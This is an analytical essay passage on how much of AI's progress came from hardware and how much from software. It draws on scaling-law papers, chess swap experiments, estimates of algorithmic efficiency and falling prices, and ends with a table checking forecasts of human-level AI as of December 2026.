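The first dramatic demonstration came from image recognition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. For 18.9% of new photographs, none of the network's five best guesses was right, a considerably lower error rate than that of the best earlier systems.

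Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network, now usually called AlexNet, in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. A graphics chip carries out many simple multiplications at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Researchers had used the main ideas since the 1980s, including backpropagation and convolutional layers, which detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets.

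AlexNet is among the best evidence for Moravec's argument that AI was waiting for hardware, because it used a method more than twenty years old that succeeded once the hardware arrived. But the method had also changed somewhat. The network used a simpler type of artificial neuron that trained faster, and a recent technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not just memorise the examples. People also had to collect and label more than a million photographs, which hardware could not have done for them in 2012.

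### The transformer of 2017

Language needed a bigger change of method. The leading neural networks for text had been long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a design from 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones instead of relying on a summary. The network learns how much weight to give each earlier token.

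*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, while an LSTM relies on a memory of them, so the transformer's advantage grows with the length of the text.

The transformer also suited the available chips. During training, an LSTM processes tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. Its designers had parallel hardware in mind, so the chips shaped the software, which then made better use of them.

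### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute, which is the total computation used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided that nothing else limited the model. The model's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

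These curves seem to provide the trend line for software that the hardware argument had been missing. They are also very flat. The loss fell in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute reduced it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the curve continued that far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating such a curve as a universal theorem, because its slope differs between experimental settings.

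Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Total training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

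This rule forces a choice on anyone with a fixed budget, since a larger model has to make do with less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

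They tested the conclusion against Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on 300 billion tokens. With roughly the same compute, they trained a model called Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The table shows the formula's results for both models and for two hypothetical larger ones, using corrected values from a later refit: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

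| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.0546 | 0.0494 | 1.9212 |
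| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla was smaller but trained on more text, which lowered its loss by more than the smaller size raised it. The net difference looks tiny, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 13.9%. But on a test of 57 school and professional subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

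Both sides can cite this experiment as evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues used small models to predict what a much larger one should look like, and the prediction worked, so ability was increasing predictably with compute. Yet Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train, and Chinchilla was better because researchers had corrected a mistake in their understanding of training.

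The formula also shows why compute is not enough by itself. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model infinitely large, the loss would fall only to 1.892. A hundred times the compute, divided equally between size and text, does slightly better, but somebody has to find 14 trillion tokens. (The formula assumes that the model sees each token once. Repeating text helps somewhat.)

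### How far the curves can be trusted

The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. The formula reported by Hoffmann and colleagues fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and rounding made the result less accurate. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with Chinchilla and the other two methods in the original paper.

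The error bars were also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error bars that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms the problem from the same chart, finding that the range for the key exponent should have been more than forty times as wide. Neither check overturned the main finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

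Long extrapolations have a more serious problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for different curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. If hardware performance doubles every two years, a factor of 146 is about 14 years of progress.

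Long extrapolations can still succeed. Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026), which describes a family of openly released models, cites the project's own report on scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times beyond the range they were fitted to. One of the possible curves was therefore close to the truth, but identifying it requires training the large model.

Developers also no longer aim only for the lowest loss on a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for that goal. A company that will run a model for millions of users would rather train a smaller one for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

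### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation per question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as an up to tenfold increase in first-stage compute would have, though answers became much more expensive.

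Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped formula:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A the ceiling, Cmid the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80% and B is 1. It reaches 50% at Cmid, 74.5% with ten times as much compute and 79.4% with a hundred times. After that, extra hardware adds almost nothing unless people raise the ceiling, which they can do partly with more hardware. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers this work, reports that a larger model overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

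It is unclear how soon such ceilings matter in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually lies beyond what most researchers can afford, and compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly. In mathematics, both predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute of those runs, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. The simpler law must eventually fail because scores cannot exceed 100%, but the early data do not show where. Doubling the compute is also a very short extrapolation compared with Moravec's, which covered a factor of 200,000.

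### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more and more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He says researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use the extra power overtake theirs.

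Sutton gives four examples. In chess and later in Go, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs built on human strategy. Learning from self-play also mattered in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

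Sutton agrees with Hofstadter that minds are complicated. Because he considers their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex", he thinks people should stop trying to write them down and instead build methods that can discover that complexity.

The essay is persuasive about which kind of research to do, but it supports the second premise less strongly. Sutton credits Moore's law with the result, yet in his own account of speech recognition, computing power had to become plentiful and somebody had to find a way to use it well. The critics were asking about the second condition. Sutton also chose his examples afterwards, and all of them are successes. Evolutionary programs were also general and used plenty of computation, but Lanier and Kurzweil agreed that they got stuck. An LSTM and a transformer are both general learning methods, so nobody in 2016 could have inferred from the lesson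 that they should look for the transformer.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker has challenged the faith in scale more directly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises Hooker's evidence that small recent models beat much larger, older ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. Comparing parameters alone exaggerates the gain in efficiency, because Llama learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text and Falcon from 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six (six FLOP per parameter per token), Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24. Llama therefore used about a fifth of the compute, though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. That is still a large improvement, and it came from better methods and data.

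### An old method on modern chips

If hardware was the obstacle, a method from around 2000 should do very well on today's machines. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and modern transformers of up to 29 million, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

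The gap grows because the LSTM gains less from each increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves, the gap reached about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it was 352-fold even against an early type of transformer. An LSTM trained with that budget would do about as well as an early transformer trained with 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Making up a factor of 352 with hardware alone takes between eight and nine doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling every two years.

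These figures are rough because the experiments used tiny models, and small errors in the slopes grow large when extrapolated so far. Researchers have spent years learning to train big transformers and hardly any time on big LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with more work. But the LSTM in the experiment was of a type available in 2012 and was trained on modern web text, so a real program from 2000 would probably have done worse.

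Taken at face value, the result refutes the idea that the old software was good enough and only the machines were too slow. But the LSTM did keep improving as its compute grew, and a delay of 17 years is far shorter than the centuries that Hofstadter expected. Someone who believed in 1998 that learning programs would improve with hardware was right, even about the programs of that time, but was too optimistic about how fast they would improve.

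Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale is hard to recognise on small machines. A researcher who thought of the transformer in 2000 could have tested it only at a scale where it looked slightly better than existing methods, or perhaps worse. Cheap computing therefore helped people find the better algorithm as well as run it. This gives the hardware argument some support that its early defenders did not offer, but it does not show how long the search will take.

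### What else the hardware needed

Besides hardware, machine learning needed algorithms, data and money. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute these models needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But Patel and Han think that this understates the work on designs, which mainly made it possible to use large amounts of compute. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and the process may become too slow. Removing these obstacles took much research, so a company could not simply buy a thousand times more chips and run the old program on them.

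Falling prices also account for only part of the growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has recently grown 49% a year. At that rate, developers would have to increase their spending on hardware about 2.75-fold every year to account for the rest. A forecaster who followed only the price of computing would have missed most of this growth. Investors paid for it because they had come to believe that larger models would be worth the money.

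Before the 2020s, most AI researchers hoped to make progress through new architectures, not scale, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* says that the leading developers "gambled and bet the farm" on scaling laws before anyone had proved them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, calls the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow. If he is right, hardware reliably produced better software for about five years, after people had found a method that could use it and before that method needed new ideas.

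### Does deep learning vindicate Moravec or the critics?

Moravec deserves more credit than the critics gave him. As he had expected, hardware did more of the programmer's work once programs learned from examples. The critics had assumed that people would have to write intelligent software, or at least understand how it works, but training made most of that unnecessary. Chalmers is a partial exception because he had named machine learning as a possible route to such software.

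But Moravec estimated the wrong quantity. He asked when a cheap machine could run as fast as a brain, but the price of such a machine is a poor guide to when anyone can afford the training, which turned out to need far more computation than running the finished program. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 operations. At 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's figure for the brain, a computer would need almost 190 years to do that. The same computer could produce a single token with Chinchilla in less than a hundredth of a second, because each token needs only about 1.4 × 10^11 operations.

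The critics' point about prediction also partly holds. Transformers did not exist in 1998 or 2008, so nobody could have derived a scaling law for them. Scaling curves later let developers plan the next model with some confidence, which was impossible when Chalmers wrote in 2010. But the curves predict loss, and no known value of the loss corresponds to human-level AI.

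## How much of AI's progress came from hardware and how much from software?

Over the same years, chips got cheaper, companies bought more of them, and researchers found better methods and collected better data. AI's overall improvement therefore doesn't directly show how much each change contributed. To measure that, researchers have to vary one factor while holding the others constant.

With small programs, an experimenter can run an old program on a new machine to measure the hardware's contribution, and a new program on an old machine to measure the software's. This is too expensive with large AI systems, so researchers collect figures on many published models and fit a formula that relates a model's ability to its training compute and release date. If newer models do better than older ones trained with the same compute, the researchers credit the difference to software, which in these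 studies usually includes training data as well as algorithms.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much computation it saves. A method that reaches the same score with a third of the training compute has the same effect as tripling the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP. A year later, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, the developer spends 2.67 times as much money, and better methods need only a third of the compute to reach the same performance. The new model uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP of physical compute and 12 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. The table divides the twelvefold growth on a logarithmic scale because the three factors multiply.

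| Source of growth | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.5 | 16% |
| More spending | 2.67 | 40% |
| Better methods | 3 | 44% |

Hardware accounts for 56% of this growth if all physical compute is counted as hardware, but 16% if only the falling price of chips is counted. The smaller figure is the relevant one for the hardware argument, because that argument extrapolates price-performance.

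These numbers are close to real ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades and that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper chips would then account for 18% of the growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a quarter of this growth in physical compute.

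### Old and new chess programs

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing swapping experiment in chess. He wanted to learn how easily people can improve software, and he saw that two kinds of match would give different measurements. An experimenter could slow the new program down until it only matches the old program on an old machine, or speed the old program up until it matches the new program on a new machine. Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Better software is then equivalent to 100 times more hardware at the old level of play and 10,000 times more at the new one. Part of the difference arises because programmers adapt their programs to the larger machines of their time.

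Hippke, who also wrote *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran several such matches. In the main one, Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, played Stockfish 13, with both running on the same modern server. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. The match result implies that Stockfish 13 is 941 points stronger than Rebel, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 has a rating of 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel plays at about 2,689 on the modern machine. Its rating on a 1994 Pentium was 2,415, so about 200 times as much computation added 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine is 1,215 points. Hippke therefore credited hardware with 23% of the improvement and software with 77%.

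These percentages depend on upgrading the machine before the program. Reversing the order requires a rating for Stockfish 13 on the old machine, which Hippke did not measure, but other measurements allow a rough estimate. When Stockfish examined only 20,000 positions per move, it played about as well as Rebel did on the modern machine. The old Pentium could examine 90,000. Houdini 3, a program from 2013, gained about 400 points between those two speeds, and a similar gain would put Stockfish at about 3,100. Working down from Stockfish's modern rating along Houdini's curve gives about 2,900.

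| | 1994 machine | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 | Roughly 2,900 to 3,100 | 3,630 |

If the new program is counted first, the new machine adds 530 to 730 points, or 44% to 60% of the total. The same four ratings can therefore show hardware contributing less than a quarter of the gain or about half, depending on the order. Neither order is more correct, because programs and machines improved together.

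One way to settle on a single number is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could be added. Here it gives hardware between 33% and 41% of the credit. But the average is only a convention for sharing credit, and it doesn't predict what would have happened if only hardware or only software had improved.

Hardware's share also depends on the length of the period. Hippke found that hardware and software contributed about equally over ten years, but that hardware contributed less than a quarter over 25 years, because each doubling of speed helps a given program less than the one before. Houdini 3 gained 303 points when it went from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 when it went from two million to four million. Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling between 1994 and the modern machine. Even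 if that rate continued, Rebel would need another 26 doublings, or a machine almost 70 million times as fast, to catch up with Stockfish. But Stockfish needed only an 800th as many positions as Rebel to play at Rebel's level. Christiano's two ways of measuring software thus differ by a factor of more than 80,000 for this pair.

Hardware did more than software, however, to reduce the cost of matching the playing strength of 1995. The program Fritz won the world computer championship that year. A team using Stockfish 8 could have won it while spending about 50 times less on computing than Fritz's team did. A team running Fritz on modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less. But software did more to make the strength of recent programs possible, and that comparison is more relevant to forecasts of human-level AI, which concern abilities that no earlier program had.

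### Does a straight line mean slow progress?

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess, huge increases in computing power and efficiency may bring only steady improvements in AI.

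But the straight line depends on the Elo scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds. The 1,215 points between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish on a modern machine correspond to odds of about 1,100 to one. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether AI's progress is linear or exponential is even harder to settle.

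Researchers made the same kind of swap outside chess with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They found that twenty years of better software had helped at least as much as twenty years of better machines.

### Estimates from 2013 to 2024

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) made a broader comparison, covering several decades of progress in fields including chess, Go, physics simulation and SAT solving. According to Hernandez and Brown's summary in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware, and progress in many fields was fairly smooth from year to year.

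Lanier did not have this kind of measurement in 2000, and it contradicts his impression that software hardly improves. Grace warned, however, that her estimates were probably optimistic. People pay more attention to problems that are seeing fast progress, and problems with a clear measure of success probably improve faster than others. The operating systems and office programs Lanier complained about have no such measure, and neither does intelligence.

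Gundlach and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that training an image-recognition network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. By comparison, computing power that doubled every two years would have grown about elevenfold in that time.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compared pairs of well-known image networks and used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement between them. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. In this field, new ideas mattered more at first, which favors the critics of the hardware argument, but larger training runs mattered more later, which favors Moravec.

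The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to hundreds of models and estimated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, while the physical compute used for training doubled about every six. Software therefore contributed about 1.5 doublings a year and compute about two, or 43% and 57% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues cautiously concluded that compute had contributed more.

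The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects this and other estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

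A simpler method is to plot how much compute models needed to reach a given level of ability. This avoids many of the formula's assumptions, but it often leaves only a few models to compare. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244 million-fold in a year, which is implausible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 make a better comparison. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b, released five years later, did far better on a test of school and professional subjects. Epoch AI calculates from GPT models like these that software improved two- to fivefold a year.

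### Methods that pay off only on large machines

An effective-compute factor represents a better method as saving a fixed fraction of compute. If the method saves two thirds in a small training run, it should save two thirds in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption by replacing a small transformer's newer components with older ones, one at a time, to measure how much compute each innovation had saved. Most saved less than half. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Some innovations evidently do the same job, so adding one saves less compute when another is already present.

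Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small training runs, far short of 22,000-fold. They closed most of the gap by extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs, 3.7-fold from dividing compute as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and 2.6-fold from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the first two changes, which save more compute as training runs grow.

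The contributions of hardware and software can't be separated cleanly, because the gain from better algorithms depends on how much computing power a group has. A small group whose training runs use 10^16 FLOP might have gained only a factor of 20 from a decade of better algorithms, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law provides over the same period. A company with a typical 2023 computing budget gained a factor of thousands. Both had access to the same published ideas, but the company gained more from them because it had more chips.

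Gundlach and colleagues give another example. A mixture-of-experts transformer uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of any size. Suppose developers stop inventing things and only train larger mixture-of-experts models every year. The models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, which shows no software progress, but their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, or almost nineteenfold in six years. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would report rapid progress in algorithms even though nobody had discovered a new one.

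These figures rest on a very long extrapolation, and other evidence is less clear. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested whether additional compute had become more valuable over time, as it should if newer methods work better at scale. Additional compute raised scores on a test of academic knowledge more in every later period than in the year from late 2022, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the result about LSTMs, because nearly all large language models were already transformers by 2022, but it suggests that changes as large as the switch from LSTMs to transformers are rare.

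### What the remainder contains

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the way economists estimate productivity. Economists calculate how much of a country's growth should have come from labour and capital, and attribute the rest to productivity. Similarly, AI researchers assume that ability equals the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so they attribute any growth that compute does not explain to algorithms.

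The calculation can go badly wrong if good algorithms need large machines. In an extreme case, ability might equal whichever is smaller, the quality of the algorithms or the compute. Suppose both start at 1 and rise to 1,000 over a decade, so that ability also rises a thousandfold. Since compute grew just as much, the calculation gives hardware all the credit, though the larger machines would not have raised ability without the better algorithms. Now suppose the machines had already reached 1,000 before the decade began, and only the algorithms improved. Ability rises by the same amount, but software gets all the credit because the hardware improved earlier.

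Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the remainder, because most of it came from better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible after comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs are not different enough to explain such a gain. Developers have meanwhile spent billions of dollars on better training data.

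Patel and Han's experiments, which found larger gains from data than from model designs, also show that software progress can look modest at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they estimate that data and model designs together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. That is about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The yearly gain is also barely larger than the improvement in the price-performance of AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49-fold a year. Patel and Han trained small models on public data and left out reinforcement learning, so the leading companies have probably done better.

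Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, including gains from later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, more than for any other input to his model of AI research. Even the lowest serious estimates are hard to reconcile with the view that software stands still while hardware advances, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which has contributed more recently.

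### The falling price of a given score

Prices offer another way to compare hardware with everything else. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

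The price-performance of chips improved less than twofold in that time, so something else must account for a factor of about 400. Over a year at the average rate, cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.49, and the remaining factor of 8.7 is unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for about 16% of the fall in price.

Better software accounts for only part of the rest. When only one company's model reaches a certain score, that company can charge a premium until competition drives the price down. Roodman and Bye suggest this is one reason the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. AI companies may also sell below cost while investors cover their losses.

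In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of competition by looking at models that anyone can download, since many companies can run these and none can add much profit. The price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on a science test and 4.7-fold on a mathematics test. After dividing by the improvement in chips, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, though their range for the science test runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Overall, their data, which end in November 2025, show prices falling five- to tenfold a year for most of the best-value models, more slowly than in Roodman and Bye's data.

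These prices are all for running a finished model and leave out the cost of training it. They therefore understate hardware's contribution, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. DistilBERT looks like a large gain from better software, but it depended on the compute already used to train BERT.

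*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the best available model rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On the science test, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. About half of the improvement in ability therefore accompanied higher spending on computation, even though, for the same models over the same months, the price of a given ability fell mainly for reasons other than cheaper chips.

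### The billionfold increase since 1970

In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg looked at a much longer period. Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without "an equally radical intelligence improvement". He thought software improvements often allowed bigger jumps in AI performance than hardware improvements did.

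He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare inventions that had to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot do what a thousand people can do in ten years, because some ideas depend on the results of earlier experiments. If he was right, more researchers and faster machines would speed up progress only slightly.

The observation is true, but it is weak evidence for this explanation. A billionfold increase is only about thirty doublings. If each doubling added 36 Elo points, as it did for Rebel, thirty would add about 1,100 points, roughly the gap between a good club player and the world champion. A billionfold increase could therefore produce a large improvement that nobody would describe as billionfold.

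AI programs also did not receive most of the increase that Sandberg described, because by Moravec's account the machines AI researchers used barely improved before 1990. Since the start of deep learning, the computation used to train AI systems has doubled every six months, a rate that produces a billionfold increase in fifteen years. AI's abilities improved radically as it received that much more computation. Methods improved too, so this doesn't prove that hardware was responsible, but the experience of 1970 to 2010 no longer supports the claim that a billionfold increase in computation makes little difference.

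### The hardware needed to find better software

Dividing the finished improvements between hardware and software also leaves out how cheap computing helped researchers find them, as it did with the transformer. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so a laboratory needs large experiments to learn which ones to keep. The studies described here count an idea that is kept as software, even if the laboratory could not have recognised its value without thousands of chips.

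Some methods would also have seemed useless if tried too early. Epoch AI suggests that training a model on human feedback, or training it to reason at length, would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Both became important with GPT-4 and its successors. Someone could have thought of either method in 2019, but would have had no good reason to pursue it until larger models existed.

The progress that these studies attribute to software is therefore partly due to hardware, though nobody has measured how much. Measuring this would require knowing which methods researchers would have found if their computers had stopped improving in 2012.

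## How did the forecasts and the doubts turn out?

By December 2026, people can check some of the dates that both sides gave. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can fail only if its date has already passed. A forecast of 2040 or 2200 could fail before then only if human-level AI arrived early. Most of the failures so far are therefore bound to be the optimists', and their number alone doesn't show who reasoned better.

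The earliest predicted date comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965. According to Chalmers, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist by 2000. Chalmers does not tie this date to a hardware trend, so Good is only loosely a hardware forecaster.

| Prediction | Test | Result by December 2026 |
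|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | A machine far better than anyone at all intellectual work | Failed |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and by 2030 at the latest | A machine that outperforms people generally | Failed for 2023, open for 2030 |
| Yudkowsky (1996): singularity by 2021 | AI systems rapidly designing better ones | Failed, after he had disowned it |
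| Moravec (1998): 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s | Speed and price of processors | Roughly borne out |
| Kurzweil (2005): 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 by 2020 | Speed and price of processors | Failed |
| Kurzweil (2005): effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Working models of every human brain region | Failed |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI by the end of the 2020s | A machine that matches people where they are still ahead | Open |
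| Lanier (2000): "a planet of helpdesks" after 20 or 30 more years of mediocre software | Share of people who maintain computers | Failing |
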